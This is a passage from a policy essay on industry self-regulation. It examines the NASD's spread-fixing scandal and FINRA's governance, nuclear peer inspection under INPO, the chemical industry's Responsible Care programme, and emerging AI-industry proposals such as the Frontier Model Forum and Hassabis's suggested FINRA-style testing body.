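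Dealers had good reason to enforce the rule on one another. They usually filled their customers' orders themselves at the inside price, even when a different dealer was quoting it. A dealer who narrowed the spread therefore cut every rival's income on that share, and might win few new orders. Rivals telephoned to complain, and sometimes refused to trade with the offender. One trader testified that such calls had influenced him as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted". This pressure resembled cultural capture, except that it acted on the industry's own members rather than on regulators.

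### Whether the dealers colluded

The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's evidence was consistent with that. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argued that preference trading and ordinary differences between shares, rather than collusion, accounted for the missing odd-eighth quotes. Under preference trading, brokers send their orders to a particular dealer regardless of its quote, so a dealer gains little by offering a better one.

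Preference trading does not explain the telephone calls, though it is a plausible reason for wide spreads. The SEC also found that the same dealers quoted differently on Instinet, a private trading system for professionals that did not show its prices to the public. On Instinet they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same shares, and about 85 per cent of their quotes were better than the inside quotes on Nasdaq.

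The dealers' reaction to publicity is further evidence against a purely economic explanation. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May 1994, just as newspapers were reporting the first study. Average spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Publicity may not be the only cause, because an NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads at a meeting three days earlier. The rest of the market changed more slowly. Dealers quoted about 12 per cent of shares priced above $10 with spreads under 75 cents before that May, and only about 22 per cent by July 1995.

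### What the NASD knew

The NASD had heard about the practice four years before the study came out. Its Trading Committee, made up largely of dealers, discussed it in June 1990 with NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff present. Two members said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect telephone calls. The committee decided that this "ethic" was an internal matter for a trade association in New York.

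In 1992 a senior NASD executive investigated why spreads were so wide. His memorandum noted the lack of odd-eighth quotes and the pressure on dealers who cut their spreads, and recommended that the NASD protect those dealers from harassment. The NASD's top managers received the memorandum but did not open an investigation. When Forbes reported harassing telephone calls to these dealers the following year, the executive told the managers he believed the report was true.

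After the 1994 study, the NASD publicly denied the allegations and paid for research to discredit them. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD prevent publication by paying $1,000. The reason given in an internal memorandum was that poor results might bring bad publicity.

The SEC thought the NASD did not act partly because it owned Nasdaq. The NASD worried that wide spreads would drive companies to list on the New York Stock Exchange instead, and it treated them as a commercial problem rather than a possible offence. It urged dealers to narrow their spreads, but a public investigation of those dealers would have hurt the reputation of the market it was promoting.

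### Whom the NASD punished

Members also controlled much of the disciplinary process. NASD staff could not bring a case without permission from a committee of members, which then judged the case. In New York, committees drawn largely from dealer firms also handled membership applications.

The dealers particularly disliked firms that traded heavily through the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which filled small orders automatically at the displayed price. The NASD made offences involving SOES an enforcement priority, set up a telephone number for reporting them and sent examiners on special sweeps. From 1993 the New York committees scrutinised applicants who seemed likely to use SOES, and the scrutiny sometimes delayed their applications substantially. The committees also pressed for restrictions on using SOES that NASD rules did not permit.

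The NASD was more lenient with dealers who broke the rules. They were legally required to honour the prices they displayed, but the NASD acted only on a written complaint and usually responded with a small fine or a letter of caution. In 1994 the SOES firms filed several thousand such complaints. An NASD committee rejected most of them, using criteria that conflicted with both the SEC's rule and the NASD's own. The table shows formal actions against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest dealers.

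| Offence | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to honour a quote | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Excessive spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Late or inaccurate trade reports | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The SEC opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, and cases over trade reports and unhonoured quotes rose sharply the next year. The SEC concluded that the NASD had made these offences a priority after learning of the SEC's concerns, as DeMarzo and colleagues' model would predict. Complaints that SOES firms filed in 1994 could also explain some of the rise in cases over unhonoured quotes, since a complaint could take months to resolve.

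This is better evidence of capture than exists for most peer bodies. The leniency lasted for years, and minutes and memoranda connect it to the dealers' influence. The NASD also obstructed firms that competed with the dealers, so both forms of capture were present. But one group of members had captured the NASD, and other members were among those harmed. However, the SEC accepted that the SOES firms might have broken rules too, and the NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings.

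### The Rudman report and the settlement

In November 1994 the NASD's board asked a committee under a former senator, Warren Rudman, to review how the organisation was run. The board excluded matters that the SEC was investigating. Rudman's report of September 1995 still identified the main weakness, calling the Trading Committee "quite literally, a traders' committee, and more importantly, a dealers' committee". Rudman wanted the NASD to separate regulation from running the market, and to give the public at least half the seats on every board.

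The NASD adopted most of this. On 10 April 1996 it filed its plan to divide the work between two subsidiaries, and the SEC gave temporary approval the next day, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996). One subsidiary regulated members and the other ran Nasdaq. Each had equal numbers of industry and outside directors, and outsiders had a majority on the parent board.

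The SEC censured the NASD that year and secured further changes in the settlement. Members' committees lost the power to block a case before it began, and professional hearing officers took charge of disciplinary hearings. The NASD promised to spend $100 million over five years on staff and surveillance systems, including a record of each order from start to finish. Staff could now bring cases the industry disliked, but they still had to persuade hearing panels on which members kept a majority because of their knowledge of the market.

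### FINRA's board and its money

FINRA says its board has 22 governors. Eleven represent the public, ten come from the industry and one is the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms. If the chief executive sides with the industry, the public governors can block a proposal but not pass one.

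The public governors must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm. FINRA's wording covers current relationships, so the rule may not exclude someone who spent a career at such a firm. The board appoints the public governors from a list that its nominating committee draws up, according to AltsWire's *FINRA Appoints Four Industry Leaders to Its Board of Governors*. Industry governors therefore help choose the governors meant to balance them. The board's chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James, and FINRA's large member firms re-elected him as a governor in July 2026 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

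In 2025 FINRA's board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms. FINRA also offered its staff a voluntary buyout and planned to cut operating expenses in 2026 to about 10 per cent below the 2025 budget. Lower fees suit members, as Allensworth and Gallagher argued about medical boards. But FINRA aims only to break even, and even after the rebates it reported net income of $252.8 million, mostly from investments. The rebates are therefore poor evidence that members are underfunding their regulator. The planned cuts deserve more attention, though it is unclear how much they will affect investigations.

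FINRA has no financial reason to fine its members, because its operating budget assumes no income from fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025 and spent the money on approved projects, such as improving surveillance, training staff and helping members follow the rules.

### Fewer penalties

FINRA's formal penalties have mostly fallen since 2020. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 come from its annual financial report, where the counting method may differ.

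| Penalty | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People barred | 246 | 227 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 328 | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Repayment to customers ordered (millions) | $25.2 | $26.2 | $24.0 | $17.1 |

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). FINRA's own count for 2024 was 730, so the total depends on which actions are included.

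Between 2024 and 2025 suspensions fell by a third, while bars, the harshest penalty for a person, rose slightly. One possible explanation is that FINRA began to settle minor cases informally, and in 2025 it expanded a programme that lets firms fix problems without a formal review. Another is that FINRA became more tolerant of everything short of the worst misconduct. Rereading a sample of closed files, as the Breyer committee did for judges, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

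Executives of small firms have said privately for years that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources or clout to fight back (InvestmentNews, *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*). Small firms may also break more rules, or have fewer staff to prevent mistakes.

In 2025 FINRA engaged two outside experts, a law professor and a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement. Their report is Eckert and Paredes (2026), *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*. They consulted investor groups and state regulators as well as member firms, according to the law firm Akerman. Hedge Fund Law Report's *FINRA Report Urges Stronger Due Process and Transparency* lists proposals for a time limit on enforcement actions, a way to challenge FINRA's demands for information, and more chances for a firm to argue its case before FINRA files charges. According to the article,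 some of these would significantly favour accused firms. A firm that stands to lose its business has a strong claim to better procedure, and providing it is not capture. Still, a body whose members help to govern it could come to put fairness to the accused ahead of the public, as Janet Smith found that Britain's General Medical Council had done.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, argues that FINRA has too much power for a private company. FINRA had accused it of misappropriating more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds, according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. In 2022 FINRA imposed sanctions and ordered the firm to stop breaking the rules. Alpine sued that October, and while the lawsuit was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding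 to expel the firm.

Alpine relied partly on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's ability to give its powers to a private body without supervising their use. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington granted Alpine a preliminary injunction. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that FINRA may not expel the firm through the fast procedure until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review has passed. If expulsion took effect first, the firm could go out of business before any public official had looked at the case.

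The judges were unanimous on that point but split two to one on FINRA's broader authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The majority did not decide whether the Constitution's appointment requirements for government officers apply to FINRA's officers. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Justice Department replied that a dispute over a preliminary injunction was poorly suited to deciding such large questions, and the Court declined to hear the case in June 2025 (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*).

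The rest of the lawsuit went back to a district court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it in April 2026. She decided seven of the eight claims in FINRA's favour and held that FINRA is a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She had no jurisdiction over the remaining claim, that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, and Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*). Other constitutional challenges to FINRA are still pending.

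### What the SEC caught and what it missed

The 2024 ruling strengthens the SEC's check on penalties that FINRA imposes. It doesn't help with cases FINRA drops, because a firm that escaped punishment won't ask for a review. To find that kind of leniency, the SEC has to examine the self-regulator's work as a whole, which it did not do well enough before 1994.

The SEC had plenty of warning. In 1963 an official study of the securities markets described dealers who failed to honour their quotes, shared customers' information and blackballed other dealers. It also described committees of members that set wide spreads. The SEC had held wider powers to penalise a self-regulator since 1975, and in its 1996 report it acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

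SEC approval of the NASD's rules did not reliably protect customers either. In 1994 the SEC temporarily approved limits on SOES, the system the dealers disliked. Spreads did not narrow overall afterwards, although the dealers had blamed SOES traders for keeping them wide. The SEC was more sceptical of a plan to replace SOES with a system that would have given dealers 15 seconds to refuse a small order, and the NASD withdrew the plan.

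One NASD rule meant to narrow spreads may have helped keep them wide. It capped each dealer's spread at 125 per cent of the average of the three narrowest spreads. If those three were all 75 cents, the cap was about 94 cents. If the three dealers cut their spreads to 50 cents, the cap fell to 62.5 cents, and any dealer still at 75 cents had to narrow theirs too. Dealers who wanted to keep a wide spread therefore had another reason to telephone and complain to anyone who narrowed theirs.

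Once the SEC investigated, it could establish more than outsiders could. Christie and Schultz had seen only that the odd eighths were missing. The SEC obtained thousands of hours of traders' recorded calls, took traders' testimony and compared their public quotes with their private ones. Unlike the two economists and the newspapers, it also had the authority to force changes on the NASD.

Along with the new boards, the SEC proposed rules on how dealers handled orders. One required dealers to publish the better prices they had been offering on private systems such as Instinet. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) studied the market after these rules took effect, when dealers could quote either under their own names or anonymously. They expected dealers to use odd price steps more often when rivals could not identify them, and their results were consistent with that. Some dealers apparently still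 feared retaliation from their peers, even though the NASD had promised to punish it.

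## Nuclear operators and chemical makers

Nasdaq dealers pressured colleagues who offered customers better prices, because it cost them money. Companies that run nuclear reactors have a reason to pressure careless operators, since one bad accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Chemical makers faced a similar but smaller risk in the 1980s. Each industry began to police itself after a disaster. The nuclear companies let inspectors into their plants, while the chemical companies mostly trusted one another's claims for about fifteen years.

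### Inside a nuclear plant evaluation

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already regulated reactors. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), the industry did not intend INPO to replace the NRC, and INPO has no legal authority over the companies it inspects. Its standards are broader than the NRC's rules and exceed the legal minimum.

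Nuclear operators pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), helped write its standards and promised to meet them. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. An inspection team usually has about 20 members, some full-time inspectors and some on loan from other plants. A visiting operator may recognise a shortcut because people at his own plant have tried it.

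When the inspectors find that a plant falls far enough short of the standards, INPO writes up an "area for improvement". INPO also monitors plants between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO collects data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly power output, and how a company can compare its reactors with the rest of the industry.

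INPO gives each plant a numerical rating, with 1 as the best. Each company receives its own report, and INPO gives out the grades for all the plants at a conference of chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal. An executive whose plant did badly therefore has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant endangers.

Reviewers from other nuclear operators have less reason than most rivals to exaggerate a plant's faults. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites the scholar Joseph Rees's observation that government regulation had reduced economic competition among nuclear operators. A company could lend a good engineer to a struggling plant without losing customers to it. Local audit firms, by contrast, were reviewing firms they competed with.

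Insurance may add to the pressure. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that under the Price–Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, reactor owners in effect insure one another. He also claims that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory. Devanney strongly admires INPO and scorns the NRC's inspectors, so his claim needs better support. Even if he is right, a poor grade may not raise a plant's premium.

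### The regulator behind INPO

INPO can't close a plant, but the NRC can. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. Both times the NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

INPO made only two disclosures in about twenty years. It may seldom have needed the threat because members fixed their problems first, or it may have been reluctant to report a member that was paying for its work. As with a low sanction rate, the number alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

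The NRC's shutdown decisions were not especially predictable either. GAO noted in 1987 that the NRC had shut five operating plants over 25 years while letting others with similar problems continue. GAO wanted the NRC to give companies clearer signals about what could lead to a shutdown. A company that doesn't know this might be extra careful, or it might see similar plants still running and assume it is safe from closure. Companies would take INPO's private warnings more seriously if they knew which findings the NRC would act on.

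### Whether INPO made reactors safer

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another to avoid an accident. King and Lenox report his claim that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

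*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's lobbying organisation, reports twenty years of consistent improvement in worker safety, public safety and plant reliability. It attributes this to several causes, including INPO, the companies' own safety culture, a strong NRC, and the NRC's greater attention to the most serious risks. NEI has an interest in reporting good news, but no obvious reason to understate INPO's contribution.

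These causes are hard to separate because almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at about the same time, leaving few outsiders to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives this as a reason such programmes are difficult to evaluate. Comparing reactors before and after 1979 doesn't help much, because Three Mile Island also frightened the companies and put the NRC under pressure. If some of the worst plants later closed, the average would have improved even without any change at the others.

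INPO's grades would allow a better test. Researchers could compare equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns over time at plants that narrowly received a poor grade and plants that narrowly avoided one. The two groups should be nearly alike at the start, so faster improvement among the poorly graded plants would suggest that the grade itself had an effect. The test would not measure how inspections affect the industry as a whole, and INPO would have to open its confidential files.

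### What secrecy costs

INPO does not publish its evaluations, and when it shares one plant's lessons with others, it typically leaves out the plant's name. Confidentiality probably makes operators more candid, as it may with the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether INPO grades its members strictly.

The secrecy affected the public regulator's work too. GAO found in its 1991 report that the NRC occasionally did not issue a notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry. This avoided duplication, and the operators still got the warning. But the NRC's notices are public and INPO's reports are not, so people living near a plant had less information than they would have had without INPO.

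Two years later the consumer group Public Citizen obtained secret INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's public ones. INPO's inspectors had found a range of operating problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* (1993). This can be read as praise for INPO's inspectors, but it also points to a weakness in the overall arrangement. A regulator can step in only on problems it knows about, and the public can object to its inaction only if they know about the problems too. Some of the problems may also have been too minor for the NRC to pursue, since INPO's standards go beyond the legal minimum.

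In 2002 a worker at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large rust hole in the top of the reactor's pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, called it the country's closest brush with disaster since Three Mile Island. The industry had by then conducted regular peer inspections for two decades. One near-disaster does not show that they were useless, because nobody knows how many others they prevented. But INPO's evaluations were not published, so outsiders could not look up whether it had graded Davis-Besse well or had warned its owner about poor maintenance. The reform needed depends on whether inspectors missed the danger or the owner ignored their warnings.

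The NRC and INPO also work closely together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other countries. INPO knows the plants well and can supply useful facts, but a regulator that writes an official safety report with the industry's own body is less likely to use it to criticise the industry. Kwak associates this sort of closeness with cultural capture, though co-writing a report is only weak evidence that the NRC has become lenient.

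### The terms of Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In industry polls, people blamed all chemical companies alike unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

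Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what a company had to organise, but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet that requirement by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

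Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because it feared antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish one another.

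The association held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss problems, and it considered the embarrassment of lagging behind in front of other executives its most effective means of pressure. INPO's conferences rely on the same embarrassment, but INPO's grades come from inspectors, whereas chemical executives were comparing their own accounts of their companies. An executive could therefore avoid most of the embarrassment by shading the truth.

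### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the programme with federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, then scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from the level predicted from its size and industry.

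Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong. Larger companies, companies with well-known names and those that made mainly chemicals were too, and they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The dirtier companies may have joined to get help or to look like the cleaner ones.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. This small difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. However, few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data for this stricter test. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other companies.

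They also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly reduction in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-member companies, but by only about 2 points among members. In their estimates for individual plants, reductions sped up by 13 to 19 points for non-members and 6 to 11 points for members. Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, or found further reductions harder for reasons the data did not capture.

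Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. To avoid blaming the programme for pollution that had led a company to join it, they looked for influences on joining that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. In an example from their earlier draft, local pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey may make the whole company more likely to join, but it should not directly make Dow's plant in Louisiana cleaner.

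"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" estimated that plants owned by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated effect of membership was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

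The exact figure is less certain than the general finding. In the earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, the main estimate was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 2 per cent less pollution to 12 per cent more. Both versions used a company's membership of the trade association before 1989 to predict whether it would take part. Companies that already belonged may have differed from others in ways that the data missed and that affected their later pollution. Even so, neither version shows any sign of a substantial reduction in pollution.

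Members could benefit without becoming cleaner. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up its new institution. Membership also seems to have reduced scrutiny from regulators. Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) found that members received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, because inspectors still came after specific events such as accidents, but planned inspections are the ones that might catch a problem before anyone is hurt.

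### Fewer accidents

The strongest evidence in the programme's favour concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimated fall was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 per cent from the same starting point. They valued this smaller effect at $180 million a year in avoided losses.

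The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators made companies more likely to join but did not otherwise affect accidents. That assumption is questionable because a company that replaces a leaking valve to satisfy a pollution inspector may also prevent an explosion. The matching method, meanwhile, can't account for unrecorded differences between companies. The true effect could easily lie between the two estimates. Both methods still showed fewer accidents among members, but the same research team found no such benefit for pollution.

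A possible reason is that an accident hurts the company that has it. It can destroy equipment and kill workers, and news of it hurts other chemical companies too. Routine emissions seldom do any of this, so members had less reason to press one another about them. This fits the theory that a shared reputation makes a group stricter about harm it fears than about harm nobody will notice. But a company would want to prevent accidents at its own plants even if it didn't care about other companies, and advice from fellow members might have been enough to help it do so.

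### Adding outside certification

By 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of Responsible Care's original requirements, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, redesigned the programme that year. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that under the new terms accredited outside auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

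According to *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King believes his research with Lenox helped change the programme. He argues that effective programmes need impartial evaluation, often by outsiders, and some outside power that can discipline members. Certification provided outside evaluation but little new power to punish.

Third-party certification had no measurable effect on pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the published version of the 2013 study, compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity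 of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Certification may have had effects too small for these studies to detect, and accidents are rare enough that even a useful reduction could go unnoticed.

The content of the audits probably matters too. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but the certificate set no fixed limit on emissions, so a badly polluting plant could still pass. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, a similar international standard with outside audits, that found certified plants cut their emissions more than others did. This suggests that checking management systems can help, but companies chose whether to seek that certificate, and those keener to cut emissions may have been more likely to do so.

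### Comparing the two industries

| | Nuclear operators under INPO | Chemical makers under Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 companies in 2011, covering the whole industry | About 180 companies in the late 1990s, with many more outside |
| Shared losses | One accident could threaten every plant, and owners may insure one another | One accident could damage every company's reputation, but routine pollution rarely did |
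| Inspection | A team of about 20 people at each site every two years | Self-assessment, with voluntary peer review from 1996 |
| Penalties | A poor grade in front of other chief executives, and possible disclosure to the NRC | Embarrassment at meetings, and a threat of expulsion that the association never carried out |
| Backstop | A specialist regulator that could shut a plant | General environmental and safety agencies, which made fewer planned safety visits to members |

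The number of members affects how much each gains from disciplining another. Suppose fixing a careless company's plant would save the industry $26 million, shared equally. With 26 members, each gains $1 million, so any of them would be willing to spend $500,000 pressing for the repair. With 180 members, each gains about $144,000, and none would spend that much alone. Real shares are unequal, and a company as large as DuPont might gain enough to act by itself. There are even fewer frontier AI companies, and they are also exposed to one another's accidents.

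The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for oil companies. It thought an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. It also thought a government agency could never match the industry's technical knowledge. But it recognised that the small number of nuclear companies made INPO hard to copy, and its co-chairman wanted any new body to supplement strong federal regulation.

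The nuclear and chemical industries differ in five ways, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered most. INPO's companies were few, faced a common danger and had a powerful regulator behind them. King and Lenox favour the regulator as an explanation and suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". That is plausible, but the nuclear case would look much the same if the small number of companies had been the main cause.

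In the chemical industry, certification changed the inspection rules while the members, their shared losses and the available penalties stayed roughly the same. Neither pollution nor accidents measurably changed. This is evidence against relying on audits of management systems alone, but we can conclude little from it about INPO's inspections, in which experienced operators examine how people run the plant and then grade it.

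The same companies had different results on accidents and pollution under the same programme, which suggests that the kind of harm matters even when the rules do not change. To separate the effect of INPO's inspections from the threat of the NRC, researchers would need similar plants with peer inspectors but a weaker regulator, perhaps in other countries. The chemical makers' trade association could send teams of experienced operators to a randomly chosen half of its members' plants, then compare emissions and accidents with those at the other half.

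## AI companies setting and enforcing rules for one another

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, are like nuclear operators in that there are few of them and an accident at one can harm the others. But they compete much harder with one another than nuclear operators do, and no specialist US regulator licenses their models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Since 2023, they have shared advice, tested some of each other's products and begun to plan a body that would set common rules.

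### What the companies have already done

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. They pledged to share best practices with one another, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Anthropic Form AI Safety Forum* reports that membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. In their joint announcement, the four companies promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but they were to settle the charter, governance and funding themselves.

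The Forum then appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole, and its founders created a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum also published an update on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This work is more like the meetings that chemical makers held under Responsible Care than like INPO's inspections. Companies can learn a lot from such meetings, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether the companies follow the advice.

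In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results. The timing meant that neither company could warn of a danger before release. Neither could make the other fix a fault or repeat the exercise.

Rivals have a reason to look hard for faults, as local audit firms apparently did when they reviewed their competitors. But two companies that review each other also have a reason to be lenient, because each knows the other is preparing a report on it. The American accountants' association did not allow two firms to review each other. Publishing both sets of results reduces the risk of leniency, though readers still have to trust each company to report everything it found.

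### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the industry would fund the body and the US government would oversee it. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. The rule would cover foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

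Hassabis wanted a majority of the board to be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They would sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Their share would be slightly larger than the half of FINRA's board that public members hold, but much would depend on who chose the independent members, as it does at FINRA. Distinguished computer scientists may also have taught or worked with the people whose models they would judge.

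Axios gives the testing period as "up to" 30 days, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as at least 30. Under the Axios version, a company could hand over a model the day before release and still comply.

The proposal came soon after the government had intervened against two of Google's competitors. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. The timing fits DeMarzo and colleagues' prediction about the threat of intervention, but the companies also had a more innocent motive, since a predictable test would suit them better than a sudden order without harming the public.

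Many of Hassabis's rivals welcomed the idea. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. But the companies' leaders disagreed about who should have the final say. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman favoured a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

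### From public oversight to a private plan

At first the Trump administration seemed likely to supervise the new body. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that the SEC would oversee, as it oversees FINRA. The SEC's authority over self-regulators comes from the securities laws, so extending it to AI models would probably have required a new law from Congress.

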